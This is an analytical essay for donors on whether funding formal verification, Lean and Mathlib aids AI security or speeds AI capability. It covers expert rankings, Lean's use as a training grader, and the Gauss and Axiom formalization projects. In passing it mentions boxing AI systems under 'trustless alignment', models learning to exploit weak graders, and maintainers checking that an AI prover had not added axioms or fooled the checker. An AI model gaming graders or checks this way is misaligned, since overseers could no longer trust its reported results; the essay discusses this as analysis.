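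Experts rate such work as worthwhile but don't put it first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Irregular and RAND, is based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society and a workshop to refine the results, with more than 20 people taking part in all. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance, behind research on getting AI to write more secure code, which ranked fifth. In a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness, which matters more to a donor, the top six were other recommendations, including a library of security resources and playbooks for responding to incidents. One author had co-founded a startup that could profit from the recommendation on formal verification, a conflict the study disclosed and asked independent reviewers to consider.

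*Expert Survey* (2025) scored research areas in AI reliability and security by multiplying importance by tractability. Six of its top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theoretical work. Neither ranking measures how much of a benefit would occur without donors, so a donor could accept both and still prefer formal work because fewer people would otherwise fund it.

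### A proof covers only what someone specified

The most common objection to verified software is that nobody knows exactly what most existing software should do. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* treats this as a serious objection. The requirements of an old program are scattered through emails, bug reports and tweets, and even its operator may not know them all. An AI system that rewrote the program in Lean, with proofs, could leave out something that users depend on.

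Two replies in the comments propose ways to reduce the problem. In one, a researcher named in the post argues that we should verify whole systems instead of their parts, because a wrong specification for a part will then show up when the larger proof fails. He gives the example of control software for an old nuclear power plant, whose designers' expertise is no longer available. Instead of reconstructing what the program was for, AI could redesign the entire plant around the simpler requirement that it produce electricity safely. This may be right in the long run, but it depends on AI systems that can redesign nuclear plants, so it doesn't help a donor worried about the next few years.

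The other reply is more useful for security. You don't have to specify everything a program should do if you only want to rule out a few disasters. It is hard to specify all of Linux, but easy to require that no program inside a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted programs) can write to a file outside it. A requirement this short leaves gaps, since a program that obeyed it could still send stolen data over a network. But people can read it and argue about what to add, which they can't do with millions of lines of code.

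Practitioners have other reservations. Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, described spending millions of dollars on formal verification and then finding more defects by testing, according to Inc. Russia. He sells testing, so he has some interest in the comparison. The heads of Proofcraft, a verification startup, have less reason to criticize the method, but they warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI also writes the specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that organizations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and that some old languages lack the mathematical definitions needed for proofs. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, has many incompatible versions. Even if AI makes proofs cheaper, banks may not replace their software.

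The donor also has to fund the right kind of formal work. According to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, mathematicians want deep, general proofs from few assumptions, while security requires broad, shallow proofs about particular systems, often from many assumptions. Adding definitions for symplectic geometry to Mathlib, for example, will do little to secure a hospital's network. Anyone who justifies grants to Mathlib on security grounds needs to explain how they would make software more secure, perhaps through better general tools or through people who learn Lean on mathematics and later verify programs.

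### Machine-checked theory for alignment

Some alignment researchers try to state and prove mathematically how an AI system could be made to do what people intend. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* argues that they should prepare for a period when AI systems can solve hard problems but aren't yet good at pursuing goals on their own. Its author expected AI to improve especially fast at formal mathematics, because a proof checker gives a clear training signal, and more slowly at carrying out long plans. AI could then supply the proofs, and theorists would lack only precise questions.

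The author suggested that each researcher write down 100 to 1,000 questions and gave them two or three months to prepare, which a commenter thought much too short. Nobody could write these questions in Lean yet. When the author, then an undergraduate, tried to start, most of the necessary objects were missing, including Nash equilibria (stable outcomes in game theory) and much of computational complexity. The project soon became too big for one person.

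This is the strongest case that formal funding adds little to AI capability, because the laboratories supply the prover, which is the expensive part, and the donor pays only for definitions and questions. The request on Manifund has the same structure and asks for only $7,000 for two months to $30,000 for six. The applicant would write formal statements of existing work in AI safety, such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and would leave most of the proofs to AI. In the smaller budget, AI subscriptions and usage cost $200 a month. That money pays for the use of models that companies would have built anyway, and a few dozen statements about logical induction are unlikely to improve them.

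The benefit may be small too. The applicant concedes that theoretical AI safety mostly lacks good definitions and conjectures, not proofs, and that there is no good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. Formal proof can't help with a question that nobody can state precisely. The applicant replies that the skills and tools would be useful later, when people need to check mathematics from AI systems they trust less. This is plausible, but it makes the grant a form of training, whose value depends on what the trained person does next.

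Other proposals are harder to defend in this way. Rajarshi, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, presented graduate-level formalization as a safety priority on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter couldn't see why getting more people to contribute to Mathlib would be good for AI safety, and asked what one would do with a mathematical AI that produced Lean proofs. The linked proposal is for a stipend to produce formal proofs as training data. A donor could still think the proposal worthwhile, but couldn't defend it by saying that it has nothing to do with capability.

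### Benefits that the laboratories supply themselves

When davidad wrote that laboratories weren't aiming for proof-like guarantees, he was describing the situation around 2023. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with collaborators at two universities and a cryptography company. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that a company is serving the public the same model it submitted for testing. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and the code is free to use.

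Laboratories were supposed to supply this sort of safety tool late or never. It is still a prototype, and running a model with it takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running it normally. Help Net Security also reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out. A donor could pay an independent group to do that, which would be more convincing than a laboratory's assurance about its own product.

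Investors are paying for verification too. Inc. Russia reports that the startup &Truth has raised $70 million and Harmonic $295 million, and that chipmakers including Nvidia are testing Harmonic's product. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) claims that verification now saves money, because developers can't safely use code written at AI speed unless a machine checks it. Its evidence is one formal-methods specialist's own project, which the paper doesn't claim is typical. If the claim is right, though, ordinary companies will buy verification to save money, and *r_s* will be high for any software that makes money.

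A high *r_s* makes the donor's other assumptions matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that *s* is 1 and *λc* is 0.5. If only 20% of the benefit would arrive without the grant, the grant does good on balance even if none of the capability would arrive without it. If 80% of the benefit would arrive anyway, the grant does good only if more than 60% of the capability would also arrive anyway. So as companies take over the benefits, a mistake about capability is more likely to change whether the grant does good on balance.

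Companies have less reason to pay for work on some systems. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* mentions shared open-source software, industrial control systems and the programs that small banks and hospitals use. Gekker and colleagues also want public investment in security measures that no single company can justify commercially. *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, criticizes AI companies for using scarce computing power on famous mathematical problems while a single faulty router can ground flights across the United States. Laboratories could do this work, but they have had little reason to hurry.

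Even a list of grants written for safety-minded donors includes some that would probably add to capability. The same post on funding formal methods recommends developing new AI agents that "bootstrap better intelligence" and better guarantees of correctness. It also proposes rewards for finding bugs in proof checkers, after its author used an advanced AI model to find soundness bugs in four of the five formal tools named, including Rocq. Such rewards fit the low-capability argument much better, since a bug in a checker undermines every assurance that rests on it. But they also carry some risk of adding to capability. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* predicts that the big laboratories will train models on Lean proofs, and a checker with fewer bugs is a better one to train on.

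## The case that formal funding speeds up AI capability

Companies can use a proof checker to train an AI model as well as to check its work, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof. If this training also improves the model's general reasoning or programming ability, a donor who pays for better formal tools helps companies build more capable AI. Most people who make this argument hope it is true, because they are building or funding such systems.

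### Lean as a grader

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He lists five properties that help, and formal proof has four of them. Everyone agrees on what counts as a correct solution, because the kernel's rules define it. Lean can check a typical short proof in seconds, and a company can run many checks at once. A pass almost always means the proof is valid, though the formal statement may not be the intended one. Formal proof lacks the fifth property, a score that ranks good solutions above mediocre ones, because the kernel only accepts or rejects. Wei thinks trainers can get around this by averaging the results over many examples.

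Other tasks have good graders too. Wei mentions competition problems with an answer key and programming problems with plenty of tests. Lean's advantage is greatest when nobody knows the answer, because it can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Open problems have no answer key, and even when there is one, a model can reach the right final number by bad reasoning.

Morph Labs, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jesse Han (AI Engineer, *Jesse Han*), built its pitch on this advantage. Quinn Dougherty's newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the best reasoning models had "hit a fundamental wall" because they could improve only on problems with known answers. Morph also promised "trustless alignment", in which people could check every output and wouldn't have to trust how the company had trained the model. Dougherty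 objected that this was boxing, or policing the boundary between an AI system and the world, whereas alignment means building a system that doesn't need policing. He wasn't sure how much the distinction mattered. It matters to a donor because more capable systems are harder to box, and Morph's method would also make the system more capable.

### Proofs that are programs

Training on proofs might also make models better programmers, because proofs and programs are closely related through what logicians call the Curry–Howard correspondence. In many programming languages, a program has a type that describes its input and output. Under the correspondence, a logical statement is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

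The Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is such a program. Given evidence that 6 is 2 × 3 and 10 is 2 × 5, it returns the number 8 with a proof that 6 + 10 is 2 × 8. When the kernel accepts the proof, it confirms that the program always returns what its type specifies. The same method works for software. A programmer could write a type that means "takes any list of numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order", and any program of that type would sort correctly.

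Programmers write most software differently, as a series of instructions that change stored values. To verify it, they often use methods based on Hoare logic, which describes what is true before and after each instruction. Take the instruction "add 2 to *x*". A proof in Hoare logic might show that if *x* is even beforehand, it is even afterwards. This proof is separate from the instruction, and nobody runs it. Lean FRO (2026) describes a similar case, Signal Shot, a project that aims to verify the messaging app Signal's protocol and its code in the language Rust. The proofs will be in Lean, but people's phones will still run the Rust code.

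People usually write formal proofs as scripts of commands for a proof assistant, and writing those scripts is a kind of programming. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, called the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and programs "much less practical" than this resemblance. The resemblance also seems a better reason to expect practice at writing proofs to help with programming, and vice versa. The Curry–Howard correspondence is exact, but it is a fact about logic and doesn't show how much a neural network learns about writing Python from proving theorems about prime numbers.

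### Dougherty's memo

Late in 2025, Dougherty posted a short memo about where this was heading. He said he was jotting it down casually so that he would have an "I Told You So" to link to in about a year.

He guessed that nine to ten figures ($100 million to almost $10 billion) had gone into automating mathematics in 2025, counting venture capital, philanthropy and part of the frontier companies' spending. He thought a proper estimate of the frontier companies' share would widen the range. In his view, the startups were mostly producing press releases to attract money and talent, and it wasn't clear what they would sell.

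Dougherty had often cited Curry–Howard as a reason for people worried about AI safety to watch these startups. In the memo he separated two claims he had been conflating. He had usually meant that a model that can write Lean proofs becomes disproportionately better at software engineering and at reasoning about programs. He expected this to matter far more if companies began to run Lean code in their products. The correspondence itself is the stronger claim that people can express what they want from a program in a particular logic and then run the proof. He pointed out that this fails in Hoare logic, where the proof is not the program. In *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he regretted his earlier lack of nuance. He thought being roughly right had been good enough when few people were making the argument, but he wanted to be precise now that more were making it.

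He roughly agreed with Morph about the grader. Lean is an "outrageously high quality binary grader", so reinforcement learning with it should produce gains, and those gains should give a company an edge. Specifically, he expected companies that use formal methods for program synthesis (getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do) to outperform other program-synthesis companies. He didn't claim that Lean would give anyone a lead in AI generally, and he offered no measurements.

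The memo's main prediction was that program-synthesis companies would take a substantial lead if they didn't start with pure mathematics as a warm-up or a way to raise money. He admitted that he hadn't fully justified it. If he is right, pure mathematics is a roundabout way to improve AI's software ability, and paying for symplectic geometry in Mathlib adds less capability than paying for tools that verify programs. Those tools also have the better security case, so the grants with the clearest benefit to donors would also have the largest side effect on AI capability.

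Dougherty also expected most mathematics companies to move into program synthesis during 2026, and they seem to be doing so. His renamed newsletter, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), tentatively counts news from Harmonic in the prediction's favor, though he couldn't tell how obvious the prediction had been. Upstarts Media's *Math-Whiz Startups Push A New Way To Check If AI Code Really* reports that Logical Intelligence, whose staff of 16 includes a Fields medalist, sells tools to check code.

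His prediction about who would lead looks weaker so far, because pure mathematics doesn't seem to have held Axiom back. The company made its name with a perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition. *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, published by the venture capital firm Madrona, reports that Axiom claims 98.93% on a test of software verification in Lean, compared with 11–12% for leading alternatives. The test measures proofs about software, which is only part of program synthesis.

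### Whether the benefit stops at security bugs

Dougherty called a successful program-synthesis product dual-use, but thought it had a good chance of helping defenders a great deal by hardening infrastructure. A commenter replied that it would help only with security vulnerabilities, that other bugs don't matter much, and that the benefit wouldn't extend beyond ordinary software security before AI progress took off. The commenter expected even that benefit to come only once models could rewrite whole codebases without making them worse, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. It would also mostly address AI-enabled hacking, which the commenter considered still largely speculative.

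If this is right, it strengthens the case against formal funding, because a gain in programming ability would help with every kind of software, including AI research, while the safety benefit would be limited to one kind of bug. But the hacking soon became less speculative. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that Anthropic's model Opus was better than him at finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. The same issue reports that AISLE found 12 such vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, apparently without formal methods. So the need for defense arrived earlier than the commenter expected, but formal methods aren't the only way to meet it. Dougherty himself recommends assuming that, by default, advances in secure program synthesis won't reach AI security.

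Logical Intelligence expects systems that search through a program's structure to beat language models that write code as text. Dougherty thought this approach would succeed only once somebody combined it with training at very large scale. He had some loose ideas about how to do that, but he declined to describe them in the 2025 newsletter because he wasn't convinced that the result would mostly help defenders and didn't think society was ready for it. His caution is harder to dismiss than a critic's would be because he wants formal methods to succeed.

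### From mathematics to everything else

In 2019, Szegedy predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade. He thought the best chance of achieving this was to build a superhuman mathematician through autoformalization. He argued that anything people can specify precisely counts as mathematics, including computer programs and physical theories. A system that could learn any area of mathematics could therefore, in his view, probably learn any science that somebody had formalized.

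He expected reasoning and translation to improve each other. A system that reasons better can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, and one that translates better has more formal material to learn from. Without autoformalization, people would have to formalize each new field by hand before the system could work on it, which would make the system much less useful. A donor who pays mathematicians to write definitions for a new field removes part of that obstacle.

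A forum user worried about a similar prospect in *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, written when GPT-3 was still startling. Neural networks of the time mostly responded to their immediate input. Text gave them a kind of memory, but mathematical claims are far more precise than ordinary text, and each result builds on earlier ones. A model that learned to predict proofs might therefore learn to develop a line of thought as a mathematician does. The user saw no way to limit which problems superhuman mathematical reasoning might solve, and couldn't rule out that they would include how to pursue goals effectively in the real world. The only direct answer to the title's question was "Unlikely", with a link to another discussion.

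Models did learn to reason at length, but OpenAI's o1 did so without any clear gain in formal proof. The forum user was right that writing out intermediate steps would help, though the steps probably didn't need to be as precise as the user thought. The lack of a bound also applies to superhuman reasoning in general, which the laboratories are pursuing anyway. A donor needs to know how much sooner a particular grant would bring about such reasoning.

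### What the promoters promise

Some funders of formal work present capability as a benefit. Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund with $9.2 million for software tools, datasets, training and riskier research. Tom Kalil, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief executive, listed "the reasoning capability of AI systems" among the things that combining AI and mathematics could advance. The fund also asked for projects with low replaceability, those "unlikely to occur under business-as-usual conditions". If Kalil is right about reasoning, the fund is selecting projects whose contribution to capability would otherwise happen later or not at all. The fund is small, though, at less than a tenth of the low end of Dougherty's estimate for 2025.

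In a forum discussion of the fund, one user doubted that anyone should want to advance AI for mathematics. Another replied that many safety plans depend on it and that it seemed better than most investments in general capability. When asked whether it might speed up automated AI research, the defender said that it plausibly would, but that programming ability mattered more. That defense is weaker if formal work also improves programming. The critic would have preferred to create safety guarantees first and add AI capabilities once they arrived anyway. The defender replied that this was already the plan, but that it couldn't work without some advances in capability.

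Companies make larger claims. Harmonic says it is developing "Mathematical Superintelligence", and one of its investors expects its system to accelerate progress in "science, engineering and general intelligence". Axiom's founder, Carina Hong, believes that artificial general intelligence requires verified generation, and Latent Space quotes her as saying, "We do not believe there is any other possible future." Szegedy was chief scientist at Morph by the time of TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), which presents formal mathematics as a way to make AI safer. Six years earlier, he had recommended much the same technology as the best way to surpass human reasoning.

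People raising money have a reason to promise general intelligence, so these statements are poor evidence that formal training produces it. They are better evidence of what the recipients would do with the money. Recipients may consider capability the main purpose of a grant, even if the donor thinks of it as an unfortunate side effect.

### How much a better grader adds

Formal funding could plausibly speed up AI capability by improving training with automatic checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats it as established that such training can substantially improve reasoning in mathematics and code, though open-ended tasks remain difficult because reliable rewards are harder to get. But many kinds of automatic check can produce these gains, so Lean's contribution depends on how much it adds to the graders companies already have.

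Suppose, with invented numbers, that training with answer keys, software tests and AI graders raises a model's score on some test of general reasoning by 20 points, and that adding Lean raises the gain to 22. A grant that makes Lean 5% more useful for training would then add 5% of Lean's 2 points, or 0.1 points. If the alternatives were poor, Lean might contribute 15 points, and the same grant would add 0.75 points. We can't tell from the verifiability or Curry–Howard arguments which case is closer to the truth.

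Companies do seem to have good alternatives. Harmonic's formal system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved similar results by scaling up ordinary chains of reasoning, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*. Models also haven't needed formal proof to learn programming. Dougherty's May-June newsletter reports that on Verina, a set of 189 coding tasks in Lean, the best model in mid-2025 wrote correct code 61.4% of the time but successful proofs only 3.6% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but that model could clearly program without being able to prove much about its programs.

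Some of the influence runs the other way, from general models to formal work. Dougherty's newsletter for the end of 2025 reports that off-the-shelf language models rose from 68% to 96% in a year at verifying programs in Dafny, another language for verified software. According to the July-October newsletter, ARIA, the British research agency, responded to this kind of progress by cancelling a planned eight-figure grant for one team to build AI specialized in ARIA's formal tools. It expected frontier models to reach the same technical goals "as a side effect", so it decided to improve the tools instead. This suggests that *r_c* is high for provers, but ARIA evidently didn't think the tools would arrive without its money.

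Formal funding could still speed up AI capability even if every laboratory had excellent graders of its own. Software tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and AI graders can accept a persuasive but wrong proof. A model under heavy training may learn to exploit these weaknesses, but Lean is much harder to exploit. Lean's advantage could therefore grow as laboratories move to longer problems with no known answers. Free tools also help companies that can't afford to build good graders, so a grant might do little for the leading laboratory but help its competitors catch up.

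Formal funding may also draw people into AI capability work, an effect that doesn't depend on graders. The critic of the AI for Math Fund worried that it would get mathematically minded people, especially unreflective ones, thinking about AI capability. Quanta Magazine reports that some mathematicians have left universities for OpenAI, Google and the mathematics startups, and that Ryu took a job at OpenAI a few months after his result in optimization theory. He had worked in ordinary prose, so his case doesn't show that formal grants cause such moves. But Dougherty, posting as Quinn in *AI security via formal methods*, worries about helping people launch careers on safety funding who then join a frontier company.

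Companies can already train models with Lean, so a donor's next grant isn't responsible for that. But the grant could give models more to train on, for example by paying for large collections of formal statements for them to attempt. Some security advocates want something similar. In his newsletter for early 2026, Dougherty endorses an op-ed by Kathleen Fisher and Gopal Sarma, which he summarizes as a call to build tests and training environments now, so that the next generation of models improves fastest at defending software. A donor who paid for those environments would be deliberately adding capability, and would have to hope that a model trained to repair software doesn't learn to attack it just as quickly.

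## The case for funding only shared infrastructure

Companies now pay for much of the proving work that a donor to formal mathematics might once have funded. ARIA cancelled its planned grant for AI provers for this reason and decided to improve its tools instead. A donor could make this a general policy by leaving proving to the companies and paying only for Lean, its kernel and tools, Mathlib and the review of contributions. Everyone can use these for free, so no company has much reason to supply them. On this view, *r_s* is high for a grant to build another prover and low for a grant to pay reviewers.

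### Why no single user pays

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. Lean and Mathlib meet both conditions. Anyone may download, copy and change them, including companies that sell AI provers. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* counts more than 9,000 code repositories that depend on Lean, and lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among Lean's industrial users.

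Paying alone for a public good is usually a bad deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of work on Mathlib costs $1 million and is worth $200,000 to each of 20 companies. The work is worth $4 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $800,000, while the other 19 would each gain $200,000 without paying. Each company would rather wait for somebody else to pay. A prover is a better investment, because the company that builds it can sell subscriptions, keep the model private and take credit for the theorems it proves.

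The argument is slightly different for reviewers' time. A million people can download Mathlib without interfering with each other, but a maintainer who spends an evening on one contribution can't spend that evening on another. Contributors pay nothing to submit, so they create work for reviewers without compensating them for it.

Donors have paid for both the code and the reviewing. De Moura writes in *Lean* that the Lean FRO has 20 engineers, is funded by donations, and is not controlled by any single company. The Mathlib Initiative, a program of Renaissance Philanthropy, supports the Mathlib library. In Massot's *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (2025), a Lean community forum thread, Oliver Nash described the Initiative as a group of people whose job is to help Mathlib's maintainers. The maintainers still decide what goes into the library. Outside organizations also handle payroll,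 hiring and legal work. Massot wrote of this work, "Nobody here is competent to do that or even willing to learn."

### What maintainers do that provers don't

*Growing mathlib* explains that Mathlib is one large library rather than many small ones because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other. Every new definition therefore has to work with the existing ones, and maintainers spend much of their effort making sure it does.

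They also try to make definitions and theorems general. For example, mathematicians often integrate a function along a path in the complex plane, and the Cauchy–Goursat theorem lets them move the path without changing the answer, as long as the function is well behaved in between. Mathlib had this theorem for rectangular paths but lacked most of the general theory. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck et al., 2026) describes how the project had to choose rectangular paths where an ordinary paper needn't specify the path, and had to find an unusual proof of a standard result. A prover that needs another shape can prove the theorem for just that shape, but the next project may need yet another. A version that covers all of them takes longer to write, but later projects don't have to prove their own.

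A definition also needs a set of basic facts that let people use it without unpacking it, which programmers call an API. After defining even numbers, a library should prove that their sums and products are even, so that nobody has to reprove this from the definition. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the process of turning a one-off formal proof into library mathematics "canonization". The result should be "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest", which can require changing the definitions and sometimes even the theorem.

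De Moura estimates that fewer than 1,000 definitions separate Mathlib from covering all of modern research mathematics. If he is right, a donor could reasonably hope to see the job finished. But the job is harder than the count suggests, since Browning and colleagues found that some of the missing definitions would take major research projects. The kernel also helps least with definitions, because people have to judge what they mean.

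### The review queue

In its *Roadmap* for the year from October 2025, the Mathlib Initiative called the review queue "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth". About 300 contributions were already waiting, with a median wait of around two weeks. The Initiative planned to hire research mathematicians to sort contributions, do a first review and pass each one to a suitable expert. By September 2026, it wanted contributors to get a response within a week in 90% of review rounds. It didn't attribute the backlog to AI, so donors had a reason to fund reviewing even without a surge in AI-written code.

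The number of maintainers has grown more slowly than the number of people sending them work. Between Rothgang's two counts, contributors rose 18%, from 650 to 770, while maintainers rose 8%, from 26 to 28.

AI tools have probably made the queue worse, though it is unclear by how much. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman describes a growing pool of open contributions and thinks AI tools are partly responsible, but admits to having no statistics over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam. Not all AI-written contributions are spam. The Lean community's *Maintainers page* lists one from a newcomer who needed some facts for solving differential equations numerically. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, produced the first proof, and the newcomer used Claude Code to simplify it. The newcomer didn't know whether such methods belonged in Mathlib and asked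 for advice. AI had made the proof easier to produce, but a maintainer still had to decide whether the library should cover the subject.

In February 2026, Kevin Buzzard asked the community what would go wrong if AI systems kept adding correct but badly written code to a copy of Mathlib (Buzzard 2026, *sloplib*). He needed many facts about elliptic curves to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and progress was slow. He pointed out that AI can't solve problems in Lean that nobody can yet state there, and thought AI could probably help people state them sooner. He had the impression that the idea horrified most maintainers, but he didn't have a coherent argument against it.

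Other members raised several concerns. Joseph Myers suspected waste would multiply. If each layer of a theory is ten times longer than it should be, a proof that rests on three layers could be 1,000 times too long. Anne Baanen expected the library to need a lot of powerful computers. Chris Henson said he already spent significant effort checking definitions that AI had helped write, though Buzzard thought checking the important ones wouldn't take long. Chris Birkbeck worried that people would stop contributing to Mathlib because nobody would get proper credit for tidying up something AI had already done.

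Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove anything without Mathlib's careful design. Buzzard also found this hard to imagine, but wondered whether past experience was limiting his imagination. If AI systems can build on their own untidy code indefinitely, they don't need careful review, even if people appreciate it. A donor's grant for reviewing would then do less for AI capability, but also less to help formal mathematics grow.

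Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already drafted a compromise, a separate library called "merely-true" for AI-written mathematics. It would accept anything that passed Lean's checks, without review. Whenever Lean changed, the organizers would delete the files that no longer worked and hope someone would use AI to repair them. This would spare Mathlib's reviewers extra work, but Morrison said in February that they had never launched it.

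### Sphere packing

The formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing is the best-documented case of a company finishing a community's project. In 2016 Viazovska proved that arranging equal spheres in a pattern called the E8 lattice packs them as densely as possible in eight dimensions. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize the proof in 2024. With several colleagues, they wrote the basic definitions and a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the proof into small steps, and opened the project to the public in June 2025. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that in this way of working a mathematician is almost a program manager, who designs the project while people around the world "fill the holes".

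In their published account, the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project say that the startup Math, Inc. told them in late 2025 that its AI system, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the code, including one they had been struggling with for months. Then they stopped hearing from the company. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, told Hariharan over coffee that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof.

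Gauss certainly replaced some community work. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss took five days, while the project's team had estimated another six months with existing tools. Hariharan told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*) that the team had set aside part of the job for a student's undergraduate thesis.

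But Gauss also depended on two years of community work. It was given about 20,000 lines of Lean and the human-written blueprint to start from, and Hariharan and colleagues stress how much it needed good definitions and detailed plans. The 24-dimensional case, which Gauss formalized in two weeks, is better evidence that it can work independently, because Math, Inc. says it gave Gauss only the original paper. But the two proofs use similar techniques, so Gauss may have benefited from the eight-dimensional code. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, and that the company couldn't formalize proofs in those areas.

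Finally, Gauss created new work for the maintainers. Before the announcement, they had to confirm that it hadn't altered their definitions, added axioms or got the checker to accept an invalid proof. Then they had to clean up the code. The eight-dimensional proof had grown to 80,000 lines, and cutting it to 60,000 was harder than generating it. According to Hariharan and colleagues, Gauss had introduced many small definitions without an API and proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss also proved a general theorem about modular forms (highly symmetric functions) that the blueprint had proposed but sphere packing didn't strictly require.

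In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis calls the combined code for both dimensions an "orphaned 200,000-line blob". He accepts that it is correct but objects that it has no intelligible interface, so people can't learn from it or build on it. He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers, with Mathlib as the one people understand and "Mathslop" as a store of theorems known to be true for reasons nobody has ever grasped.

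Bessis also argues that Math, Inc. destroyed the incentive to do the rest of the work. The company got the credit for formalizing a famous theorem first, and mathematicians give little credit for cleaning up afterwards. He thinks he removed others' reason to write up his own best theorem in the same way, by announcing it on the last slide of a talk and never writing it up himself. He quotes Massot, who feared that companies would do the same to the whole field and advised young people to choose "less shiny projects".

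"Orphaned" seems too strong. The maintainers say they are still working with Math, Inc. and volunteers to shorten, generalize and reorganize the code before merging it into their own repository. They admit that their standards are lower than Mathlib's and that the code doesn't meet them yet. The point about incentives is more persuasive, and it supports the case for donations, because if cleaning up code brings neither profit nor prestige, a salary may be the only reason for anyone to do it.

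Math, Inc. accepts part of the criticism. Poiroux said that his small team couldn't improve Gauss and contribute to the project at the same time, and that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences". The company says that organizing and maintaining formal proofs is harder and more consequential than producing them, and it promises to help keep the code usable. It had already used Gauss to cut the code for both dimensions from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. So a company can use the AI that wrote the code to do some of the cleanup, though in this case people still had a lot left to do.

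### The Stacks Project

In November 2026 Axiom announced a far larger formalization, of the Stacks Project, an open online reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started it in 2005, and many mathematicians have extended it. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. That is about seven times as much code as all of Mathlib.

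Axiom's result challenges the infrastructure argument more than Gauss's did, because Axiom set out to build a library. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom called algebraic geometry a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics. He said researchers who wanted to check new work in the field did not have much to build on, but "now they do." If the definitions are good and outsiders can use them freely, Axiom has supplied something that companies will neglect, according to the public-goods argument.

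The project still relied on donated work, since mathematicians had spent two decades writing and organizing the Stacks Project, the text that Axiom's agents translated. This gave Axiom a great advantage. The text already had general definitions and a consistent order, so mathematicians had already made many of the choices that Gauss made badly. Formalizing a field without such a reference work would be a harder test.

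The amount of work Axiom's code creates for the community depends on how people use it. Mathlib has taken about nine years to reach 2.2 million lines, or roughly 240,000 a year. At that rate, the maintainers would need more than 60 years to add 16 million lines. Even if they could shrink the code by 60%, as Gauss did with its own, they would need about 26 years. They might do better to leave it outside Mathlib and take only what they need. Birkbeck had suggested something similar in reply to Buzzard, proposing that AI could quickly build a kind of trial version of Mathlib to show people which definitions turned out to be useful.

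Axiom responds to the charge of slop by saying that it thought about reuse from the beginning. Its chief executive, Carina Hong, said the team hadn't been sure AI could "preserve the beauty of Stacks". One of the company's Lean experts taught the agents taste, and Hong says they have since picked up more on their own. She agrees with the critics that bad early engineering choices make a library hard to extend.

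The best test is whether other people can build on the code. According to Inc. Russia, Axiom soon used its own library of formalized mathematics in a new proof of a theorem that Pierre Deligne had proved in 1974. This is some evidence that Axiom can reuse its own library, but specialists have yet to review the proof. Other people would find the library harder to reuse, because they don't know why the agents chose one definition over another.

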